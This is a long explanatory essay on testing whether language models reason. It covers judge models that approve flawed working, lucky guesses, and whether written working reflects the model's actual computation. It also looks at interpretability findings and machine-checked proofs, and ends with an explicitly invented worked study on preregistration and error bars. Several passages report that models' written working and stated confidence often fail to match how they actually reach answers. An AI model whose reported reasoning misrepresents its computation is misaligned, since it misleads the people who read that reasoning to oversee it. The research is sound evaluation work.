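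The planted errors were mild. A program changed one number and left the later steps alone, so a lenient judge could treat the change as a typing mistake. CoT-Pass@k excludes wrong answers automatically, so a judge's willingness to approve them doesn't affect the score directly. Checking that the working agrees with the answer should catch some lucky guesses, because a guessed answer often doesn't follow from the steps before it. The judges caught few solutions whose last quarter was missing, though a long solution may have reached its answer before the cut. This check won't catch the pupil who crosses out the sixes, because that working does lead to the answer.

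Stronger judges may do better, but they aren't reliable either. Sun and colleagues, cited by Taşaltı and colleagues, gave leading models solutions with right answers but invalid reasoning, and the models accepted up to half of them as flawless. Working can mislead people too. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who couldn't check the answers themselves were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they saw the working than if they saw only the answer.

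Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much the judge changes the score. CoT-Pass@64 was on average 19.7 points below pass@64 for older models from the Qwen2.5 family, but only 4.1 points below it for newer models. Their main judge approved 62% of the older models' right answers and 95% of the newer models', so the newer models may simply write better working. The judge's approvals can't confirm this, however, because it misses planted errors.

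Wrong approvals matter more when k, the number of runs per problem, is large, because one approval is enough for the model to get credit for a problem. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 10% of flawed solutions, and a model reaches the right answer through flawed working in 20 of its runs. The chance of at least one wrong approval is 88%. A tester would do better to report the share of right answers that have sound working.

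Planted errors can also help correct that share. If the judge approves a share a of sound solutions, a share b of flawed ones and a share q of the model's right answers, the share of right answers with sound working is

(q − b) / (a − b).

With a = 95%, b = 30% and q = 80%, this is 77%. The formula fails if a and b are equal, as they nearly were for the changed numbers, because the verdicts then carry no information about that kind of error. The correction also works only if the planted errors resemble the model's real mistakes.

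### Where the chance of success rises

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to look for lucky guesses without a judge. They cut off a model's working at several points, had the model continue 128 times from each, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. In a sound solution, this success rate might be 10% at the start, 60% once the model has found a useful equation, and 95% once it has solved the equation. If the rate is still close to zero just before the final answer, a right answer was probably a guess, because the model almost never reaches it from the same working.

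The researchers flagged a late jump if the rate was below 5% at the second-to-last of 20 points. They looked only at right answers, on AIME 2024 problems that the model didn't always solve. The share of these answers with a late jump was 20% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% for Qwen2.5-7B, 5% for Llama 3.1 70B, and zero for Qwen3-32B, the larger of the two reasoning models. On MATH-500, which is easier, the share was below 2% for all six models. The researchers also used late jumps to correct the two Qwen2.5 models' pass@k scores on AIME 2025, and found that guessing can inflate such scores considerably.

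In one flagged solution, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long stretch of working that got no closer to the answer, then gave the correct answer, 80. The output also stated that the working didn't support this answer, but testers can't rely on such statements. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared how confident the wording of each step sounded with three measures of the model's internal confidence in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. The wording often matched the measures poorly, and the measures disagreed with one another.

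The success rate can jump late even when the model didn't guess. In another solution, Qwen2.5-7B did the difficult algebra without trouble, and its success rate then rose sharply after a simple calculation that it tends to get wrong. If a model nearly always fails the last calculation, a run that gets it right will look like a guess. The method also can't detect recall, because a model that has memorised the answer has a high success rate from the first word, as does one that reliably works the answer out.

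Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, overlook this second possibility. They found that when Qwen3-1.7B wrote out long working, the share of solutions likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But the model wrote out its working in every continuation, so it may well have needed to. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication, which a model may reliably get right but still needs to work through.

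Du and colleagues' main result is that readers can't easily tell which steps matter. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from 52% to 94%. Judge models picked out the important steps somewhat better than a simple baseline, but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allows.

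The study also gives weak evidence against slips as the cause of wrong answers. If a model makes a slip and doesn't notice it, the chance that it will end with the resulting wrong answer should rise suddenly. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote long working, that chance rose gradually for 59% of its wrong answers and suddenly for 24%. The evidence is weak because the chance can also rise gradually after a slip, if the model becomes less and less likely to go back and correct it.

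### Whether the model uses its working

Even if the working is sound, the model may have reached its answer in another way. Researchers have tested this by replacing, altering or deleting the working.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm explored it, and a correct path. For one model, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of a different maze. This model solved 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on the correct records and 10.0% for one trained without records.

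The researchers swapped the records during training, and the model learned to write irrelevant records of its own. People sometimes describe this as replacing a model's working with nonsense, which leaves out the training. The experiment shows that writing extra text can help a model even if the text doesn't describe how it finds the answer. It doesn't show that a model trained on correct working would do just as well with someone else's working.

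The model trained on correct records usually did write correct ones. A program checked every step, which avoids the problem with judges, and 97.7% of the right paths through familiar kinds of maze came with a valid record. In a separate test with harder mazes than any in training, the figure fell to between 52% and 62%, so right answers to harder problems often came without valid working.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the working with rows of dots. In one task, a tiny model got a list of two-digit numbers, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and had to decide whether any three had first digits that add up to a multiple of ten and second digits that do too. In this list, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. The model solved the task perfectly when it had dots before the answer, but failed without them.

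The model learned to use the dots only because its training also included worked examples in which no step depended on another. It didn't learn when the examples had dependent steps. The theoretical reason is that each dot gives a model room for more calculations side by side, but not for a long chain in which each calculation needs the result of the one before. On problems that require such a chain, the written steps probably are part of the computation.

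In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested individual steps in the ordinary working of large models. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer straight away, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two changes. They called a step decorative if the average was at most half a percentage point. On a set of competition problems, nearly 30% of steps were decorative for Nemotron3-Super-120B and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B.

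In a separate test, the researchers deleted steps from the working. Accuracy stayed largely intact when they removed the lowest-scoring half, but dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. This drop is good evidence that the models used some of their steps, so the first result doesn't mean that any half of the working is dispensable.

A step can also get a low score even when the model uses it. Suppose the working for the bakery problem contains 24 − 9 = 15, and a researcher changes the 15 to 16. A model that still answers 8 may not have used the step, or it may have detected the error and recalculated. Taşaltı and colleagues cite another concern from a study by Garcia, which found that the effect of altering working depends on where the text states the answer, not on where the computation happens.

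### What the text reports and what the model computes

These experiments mostly test whether the working describes the computation that produced the answer, which is a separate question from whether that computation is reasoning. The dots didn't describe any computation, but the model that used them could solve new problems of the same kind. Qwen3-0.6B accurately wrote that it was guessing, but the guess still wasn't reasoning.

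Kambhampati and colleagues argue that nobody should treat the working as a record of the model's thinking. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing forces the working to be accurate. They accept that the working may sometimes make sense to a reader, but say that users can't rely on it to do so.

Kambhampati also has a hypothesis about the computation itself. He told Quanta Magazine he thinks models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the working adds text to the prompt that makes a suitable answer more likely to come up, much as people mumble to themselves to jog their memory. The exact words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful.

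The experiments with swapped records and dots support Kambhampati on the first question, but they are weak evidence for approximate retrieval. Both used small models trained for a single task, and those models solved mazes and lists that weren't in their training data. Altered riddles, which look familiar but have a different answer, are a better test of approximate retrieval, and they don't require anyone to read the working.

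Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta that she worries about models that are right for the wrong reasons. Her group had found models using superficial shortcuts to do well on a set of visual puzzles. She accepts that a system nobody understands can still be useful, citing AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. But she thinks that to trust a model, people need it to be right for the right reasons, especially where they can't easily verify its answers.

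Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to qualify every success with an explanation of how they did it. He also said that OpenAI's model reasons like a human, and that anyone can read the chain of thought behind its solution to the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics that the model solved in May 2026. But OpenAI published only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can use the summary to check that the argument is sound, but not to find out how the model arrived at it.

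Bubeck's attitude makes sense for a proof, because a sound proof stays sound however someone found it. It is less helpful for predicting how a model will do on other problems. The pupil's answer to 16/64 is right, but anyone who knows how the pupil got it can predict the mistake on 13/34.

### Looking inside the model

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for intermediate steps inside two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6), without writing any working. Both models benefited from filler such as dots without special training, whereas Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from it in earlier tests. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21% to 24% on the atomic numbers and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations.

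The researchers translated the model's internal state at each dot into the number it most strongly suggested. When the model answered correctly, the first atomic number tended to appear early in the row of dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two atomic numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

To test whether the model used these internal values, the researchers copied its state at the dots from one problem into another. With systems of equations, this changed the answer 35% of the time. In 6% of cases, the model gave the answer that the copied state should lead to. The state at the dots therefore affects the answer, although most changes only spoiled it.

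This explains the inconsistency more precisely than a list of right and wrong answers. DeepSeek V3 looked up the two facts but failed to add them about three quarters of the time. That is too often to call the errors slips, but the model had most of a method and may only have needed room to write the two numbers down. The missing sum is weaker evidence than the numbers that were found, because the model may have stored the sum in a form that the researchers' method couldn't read.

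In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how several language models answer short arithmetic problems directly. They found that a small set of neurons, the individual units of the network, did most of the computation. Each neuron responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and made the matching answers more likely. Combinations of these rules of thumb explained most of the models' accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models used neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers.

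A model that relied on such rules would be inconsistent across sums and would tend to get the same ones wrong each time, whereas a slip can happen on any sum. Suppose that for 34 + 47, one rule favours answers from 75 to 90 and another favours answers that end in 1. Only 81 fits both. If the first rule covered 70 to 95, then 71 and 91 would also fit, and the model could easily choose one of them. Whether the rules count as a method depends on the problem family, since they might cover every two-digit sum and still fail on longer ones. The study doesn't show how a model adds when it writes out each digit.

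To test the claim about consistency in this way, researchers should compare right and wrong runs on the same family of problems. If the same intermediate values appear in both and a single step goes wrong at random, the model has a method but sometimes makes mistakes. If the right runs depend on rules that happen to fit those problems, it doesn't have a general method. Outsiders can currently do this only with models whose internals are public, which excludes the leading commercial ones.

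### Computer-checked proofs

In a proof, the working is the answer, and a program such as Lean can check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude had produced, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirms a 76,000-line version.

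A proof that long can't be right by luck, the way a final answer can. Even if every line of the shorter version had a 99% chance of being right by luck, the chance of them all being right would be about one in 10^332. A system that consults Lean as it goes can discard lines that fail, which improves the odds enormously. But Lean checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it helps prove the theorem, so blind trial and error would still be hopeless. People still have to confirm that the theorem Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis, but they can do that by reading the statement and its definitions, without reading the millions of lines that prove it.

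The proof is therefore very strong evidence for the existence reading, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds. It could have come from a system that settles one in two open problems of this difficulty or one in a thousand. To tell which, readers would need a count of failed attempts on this and other problems. According to Quanta, OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem "in one shot". That gives some information about the attempts at this problem, but not about how many other open problems the company had tried.

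It is also hard to tell how much the model contributed to the success. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Early guidance can help a lot. When Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the first 20% of a stronger model's working, the weaker models began to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

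A tester could measure the value of human guidance in a similar way, by having the model continue the transcript many times from just before and just after each of the mathematician's messages. If the success rate rises from 2% to 40% after a message, the mathematician deserves much of the credit for that part of the proof. If it is 40% both times, the message made little difference. This would take far too much computation for a proof as long as that of the Riemann hypothesis, but a tester could do it with short theorems whose proofs Lean checks in seconds.

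## One complete test of the claim, with numbers

A single study can combine the measurements described so far. The study in this section and its results are invented, but the arithmetic is correct. The study tests whether a model can reason, but not consistently, about puzzles in which the solver uses clues to put five people in order.

### The puzzles

In one such puzzle, five people ran a race. The clues are that Farid finished last, Mia finished fourth or later, Tom wasn't first, Tom wasn't second, and Ana wasn't first. The order must be Leo, Ana, Tom, Mia, Farid. Every puzzle has five clues, and leaving out any one of them would allow a second order. There are 120 ways to order five people, so a blind guess is right 0.8% of the time.

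The tester uses 200 puzzles. Half are race puzzles drawn at random from a published collection that a program generated. A model may have seen them in training, or it may have learned shortcuts that work in the race format. The tester generates the other 100 with the same program and puts them into a format made for the study, in which five people arrive at a dinner and each clue is about who was already there. The clues about Farid and Mia would be that Farid found everyone else there and Mia found at least three others.

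Each puzzle comes in five wordings, and the tester runs each wording four times, which gives 4,000 answers. The five versions of a puzzle must differ only in wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what has to stay constant: the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method.

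A smaller set of 60 dinner puzzles tests the effect of length. Thirty have eight clues and thirty have ten, and every clue is necessary. The tester runs each puzzle four times, with the same wording each time.

The best models of late 2026 would probably solve nearly all puzzles this short. Testing them would require puzzles with more people and more clues, but the design of the test could stay the same.

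### Publishing the plan first

The tester publishes the whole plan before the first run, which is called preregistration. The practice spread in psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. In one large project, 97% of the original studies reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the replications did.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that experiments on models need preregistration even more. Another run costs pennies and takes seconds, so a researcher can try many prompts, models and settings and report only the combination that worked. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency to be pulled towards a number just seen, under 2,430 combinations of them. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect.

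| Choice | What the tester writes down |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact dated version and the dates of the runs |
| Settings | Temperature 1, and at most 8,000 tokens of working and answer |
| Tools | None |
| Prompts | The full text of the instructions and of all five wordings |
| Scoring | A program compares the final line with the correct order, and all five places must match |
| Exclusions | The tester repeats a run only after a server error. A refusal, an unreadable answer or an unfinished one counts as wrong |
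| Stopping rule | The tester completes every planned run, and adds more only under a rule in the plan |
| Thresholds | The numbers in the decision rule |

The line on exclusions can change the result. Suppose a model is right in 80% of runs, wrong in 10%, and runs out of room in the other 10%. If the tester sees this and then drops the unfinished runs, the success rate rises from 80% to 89%.

A lower temperature would make the answers vary less, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it for that reason. Suppose a model's success rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At a temperature of zero, each rate becomes either 0 or 100%. The variation between runs disappears, but the variation between questions, which extra runs can't reduce, triples.

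Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that these are exactly the conditions in which people try many versions without reporting them. In favour of Horton's side, a sceptic can cheaply repeat the study with 200 fresh puzzles, but the repeat doesn't reveal what the first tester tried and dropped. In Vaccaro's template, researchers are therefore also asked how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

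Preregistration varies in strength. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) is preregistered on a public registry, with a note that the researchers had already seen one model's accuracy on two of the tests. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses "pre-registered" to mean that the researchers saved their predictions in their own time-stamped files. That is better than nothing, but outsiders have to trust the dates.

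Registered plans can also turn out to be flawed. Fascendini and colleagues had registered that only the standard answer to each riddle would count. When they read the responses, they found other logically valid answers, so they accepted those in their main analysis and put the stricter results in an appendix. The change raised people's score on the real riddles from 37% to 51%, but the main finding held under both methods. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) applies a much harsher rule, under which one recorded deviation reduced every claim from the affected study to "descriptive only". A reasonable middle course for the puzzle study is to report results under both the registered and the revised plan, and base the verdict on the registered one.

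### The decision rule

A useful plan states the conditions for giving up its claim. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of when AI agents stop searching, committed to withdrawing one claim if its first hypothesis failed for two of three small models. The puzzle study needs such a condition for each half of the everyday claim.

The rule uses 95% intervals. These are ranges calculated so that, over many studies, about 95% of them contain the true value.

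1. "Capable" fails unless the whole interval for success on the dinner puzzles is above 20%.
2. "Not consistently" fails if the whole interval for success over both formats is above 99%.
3. If both halves survive, the results favour lucky matching when the whole interval for the fall from race puzzles to dinner puzzles is above 10 points.
4. They favour slips when three conditions hold. The interval for the fall lies between −10 and 10 points, at most a tenth of the variance lies between puzzles and at most a tenth between wordings, and success falls with the number of clues as a constant slip rate predicts.
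5. In all other cases, the verdict is that no account fits.

The 20% in the first step is far above the chance rate of 0.8% because a model can guess from partial information. In the race example, a solver that used only the clues about Farid and Mia would know the last two places. It could then guess the other three and be right one time in six, or 17%.

The second step needs extra puzzles because no result of the main study could refute "not consistently". Even if a model got all 4,000 answers right, it would have solved only 200 different puzzles, and the lower end of the interval would be about 98%. For any model that scores above 98%, the tester therefore generates 1,000 more puzzles, half in each format, and runs each once. A model passes if it makes three errors or fewer, which puts the interval above 99%. A model with a true success rate of 99.9% would pass about 98% of the time,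 and one with a rate of exactly 99% would pass about 1% of the time.

The 10-point margins are a judgement, but they have a precedent. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a familiar physics formula stops applying. The researchers predicted that accuracy would come within 10 points of accuracy on ordinary problems if the prompt stated the correct formula. The gaps ran from −8 to +14 points across 16 model configurations, only 6 of which met the registered condition. The paper reports this result and the outcome of every other rule. Several registered predictions also failed in *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which reports them all.

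### Two models that both average 80%

The tester runs two models. Model A solves 80% of the puzzles in each format. It can fail any puzzle in any wording, and its mistakes show no pattern. Model B solves 100% of the race puzzles and 60% of the dinner puzzles. It solves the same 60 dinner puzzles in every run and never solves the other 40.

A leaderboard would show the two models as equal. It might also give them the same error bar, which would be wrong for one of them.

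### Error bars for grouped answers

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured average. If all 4,000 answers were independent, the standard error of an 80% average would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 4,000), or about 0.6 percentage points.

Answers to the same puzzle are usually not independent, though. Once Model B has solved a puzzle, the other 19 answers to it add no information. It has effectively given 200 answers, so its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points. (The tester fixed the number of puzzles in each format, and taking that into account brings it down to 2.4.)

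Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula that covers both cases. With n puzzles and r answers to each, the standard error is

√((V + W/r) / n),

where V is the variance of the success rate between puzzles and W is the average variance between runs of the same puzzle. For Model A, V is 0 and W is 0.16, which gives 0.6 points. For Model B, V is 0.16 and W is 0, which gives 2.8.

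In practice, the tester only needs to calculate the share of right answers for each puzzle, take the standard deviation of the 200 shares, and divide by √200. This doesn't require knowing V or W. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for such calculations.

Real models seem closer to B than to A. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. For a typical model, 74% of the variance was between problems, so an interval that treated every run as independent was about half as wide as it should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate. If 74% of the variance in the puzzle study were between puzzles, the standard error would be about 2.5 points.

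Running the same puzzles more times would barely reduce the uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would have narrowed a typical model's interval by only 14%. Running 4,000 different puzzles once each would give an uncertainty of 0.6 points for either model, but it would not show whether a model fails the same puzzles every time, as B does, or different ones from run to run, as A does.

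Repetition is more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. Some questions are hard for both models, and comparing the models question by question cancels out that shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs, which averaging over repeated runs reduces. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Using both methods reduced the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

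The right error bar also depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST (February 2026), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind. Model B's score on these 200 puzzles has no uncertainty, because another run would produce the same answers. The 2.8 points measure the uncertainty about how it would do on other puzzles from the family, which is what the claim concerns.

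The usual formula doesn't work for Model B's race puzzles. The model got all 100 right, so the formula gives an error of zero, which would mean the model could never fail one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for small test sets, such as the Wilson interval. When a model solves all n puzzles, the lower end of that interval is n / (n + 3.84), which is 96% for 100 puzzles.

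### Applying the rule

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Race puzzles | 80% (78% to 82%) | 100% (96% to 100%) |
| Dinner puzzles | 80% (78% to 82%) | 60% (50% to 69%) |
| Is "capable" refuted? | No, 78% is above 20% | No, 50% is above 20% |
| Is "not consistently" refuted? | No, the average is far below 99% | No, the average is far below 99% |
| Fall from race to dinner | 0 points (−2.5 to 2.5) | 40 points (30 to 50) |
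| Variance between puzzles | None beyond chance | All of it |
| Averages for the five wordings | 78% to 82% | 80% for each |
| Eight clues | 71%, with 70% predicted | 57%, with 44% predicted |
| Ten clues | 63%, with 64% predicted | 60%, with 36% predicted |
| Verdict | Slips | Lucky matching |

Both halves of the claim hold up for both models, so "it can reason, but not consistently" is an acceptable description of either, though the later steps distinguish between them.

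Model A's 80% on five clues corresponds to an error rate of 4.4% per clue. If that rate is constant, success should fall to 70% with eight clues and 64% with ten, and it does. The match is informative because the interval for ten clues, about 54% to 71%, is narrow enough to exclude the 80% expected if length made no difference.

Model B's results for longer puzzles are less certain. It solves any given puzzle either every time or never, so its 60% on ten-clue puzzles comes from only 30 independent results, and the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The verdict doesn't depend on these results, because the drop between the formats is enough to support it.

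That verdict explains only the 40 points that Model B lost. The model can't have memorised the dinner puzzles, and 60% is far too high for guessing, so it may have a method that works for some of them. The result also depends on the threshold. If the tester had required 60% for "capable" instead of 20%, the claim would have failed for Model B, whose interval starts at 50%.

A model like T, which always solves the same four fifths of the puzzles in both formats, would get the verdict that no account fits. Its success rate doesn't drop from one format to the other, but its failures aren't slips, because they all come from the same puzzles. This verdict may be common. In the programming tests by Zhou and colleagues, at least 59% of the variance for every typical model was between problems, while the rule for slips allows at most 10%. But those problems ranged from easy to hard, and puzzles of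 the same length should be more alike in difficulty.

### The new format may be harder

Model B may have done worse on the dinner puzzles simply because they are harder. Mia's clue takes an extra step, since the solver has to work out that someone who finds three others there came fourth or later.

To check this, the tester gives both formats to people. Fascendini and colleagues had 100 people each solve six riddles on paper, three of each kind, and excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. The same design with 120 people would give 360 answers per format. Suppose they get 84% of the race puzzles and 80% of the dinner puzzles right. This 4-point drop has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the dinner format is at most slightly harder for people. Model B's drop is 36 points larger, with a margin of error of about 11 points on that difference. If people's scores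 had also dropped by 40 points, the tester would have to withdraw the verdict of lucky matching.

Testing people can't settle the matter completely, because a format may be hard for a model for reasons that don't affect people, such as how the model divides words into tokens. A good further check is to write two more new formats, perhaps about people in a queue and people of different heights. If Model B scores 100% on race puzzles and about 60% in all three new formats, it's unlikely that each new format is hard for a separate reason.

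### The prompt may have been poor

A defender of either model can say that a better prompt would have raised its score, so the tester should make a fair effort to find a good one, using a fixed number of prompts and puzzles that are not in the test. The plan might allow ten prompts, tried on 40 puzzles, 20 in each format. The tester picks the prompt with the highest total score and never uses those 40 puzzles again.

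The separate puzzles are necessary because the highest score among ten prompts tends to exceed that prompt's true success rate. Suppose all ten prompts have a success rate of 80%, and the tester runs each once on the 40 puzzles. The highest of the ten scores will average about 89% by luck, so reporting it would overstate the model's success rate by about nine points.

In *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of models that give in to a majority, the researchers chose each model's prompt format using only development questions and recorded it in a file before that model's test runs. They changed some rules from one model to the next, always using the new model's development questions, and recorded the changes.

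An eleventh prompt might have done better, so the verdict applies only to the model with this prompt. A critic who has a better prompt can test it on fresh puzzles. The objection is weak for Model B, which got a perfect score on the race puzzles with the same instructions. It is stronger for Model A, because an instruction to check the order against every clue might catch most of its slips. That would make Model A more consistent, but it would also support the view that the model has a method.

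### The model may lack one skill

Model B may be able to order people but not work out someone's place from the phrase "found three others there". Its low score would then reflect that missing skill, and it would be wrong to attribute its success on race puzzles to luck.

To separate these possibilities, Ran and colleagues wrote problems on 72 physical mechanisms, each in four closely matched versions. The standard formula works in one version, but a changed condition makes it wrong in the other three. Of those three, one gives no hint, one states the correct formula, and one only warns that the standard formula doesn't apply. For example, the warming effect of a small rise in carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the rise, but for a doubling that approximation gives 5.35 watts per square metre instead of the correct 3.71.

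Accuracy fell by 13 to 57 points when the standard formula stopped working. The warning recovered 0.7 to 8.4 points, while stating the correct formula closed most of the gap. On 17 of the mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 23% to 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and to 97% with only the right one. The model could evidently do the calculation, and its main difficulty was finding the formula.

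A missing formula doesn't fully explain these results. When the researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Flash whether the standard formula was valid, it was more likely to reject it in cases where the formula was invalid. But about half of its wrong answers matched the standard formula's result, whether it had accepted the formula (52%) or rejected it (53%).

The puzzle tester can run a similar test with new dinner puzzles. One version adds a sentence explaining that a person who finds three others there is the fourth to arrive, and another only warns that these puzzles differ from race puzzles. The explanation doesn't give away the order, so the model still has to work it out. If Model B rises from 60% to nearly 100% with the explanation, it has a method for ordering people and lacked one step. It would then be accurate to say that the model can order people from clues about places but often fails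 when the clues are about arrivals. If the explanation doesn't help, the lack of that step is a poor explanation for the model's failures.

Wrong answers can also be evidence. Ran and colleagues calculated in advance what the wrong formula would give, and 32% to 69% of the open models' wrong answers came within 2% of that value. A model that takes "found three others there" to mean third place will give a particular wrong order in some puzzles, and the tester can list these orders before the runs. There are 119 wrong orders, so random errors would seldom match the list.

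This follow-up doesn't overturn the original verdict, because the tester had defined the family to include both formats and Model B did badly on one of them. A narrower claim about the model is a new claim and needs its own plan and puzzles.

### A checklist for other people's claims

Few claims about reasoning come with a study like this one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence expires when the system changes. The same standard works for claims that a model can or can't reason. A reader can ask:

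- Which dated version of the model is the claim about, and is it still the version in use?
- Which problems does it cover, and with what prompt, settings and tools?
- What does "capable" mean, and what success rate would have been too low?
- Which result would have refuted each half of the claim, and did anyone write that down before the runs?
- How many problems and runs lie behind the examples?
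- How often would a guesser succeed, including one that can rule out some of the answers?
- Did the test include problems that the model can't have seen but that need the same method?
- Did the tester repeat each problem and reword it, and do the failures fall on the same problems each time?
- How many different problems were there? If the error bar is based on the number of answers instead, it is probably too narrow.
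- Who chose the prompt, after how many attempts, and on which problems?
- Have people tried the same problems?
- Does the report include predictions that failed and changes to the plan?
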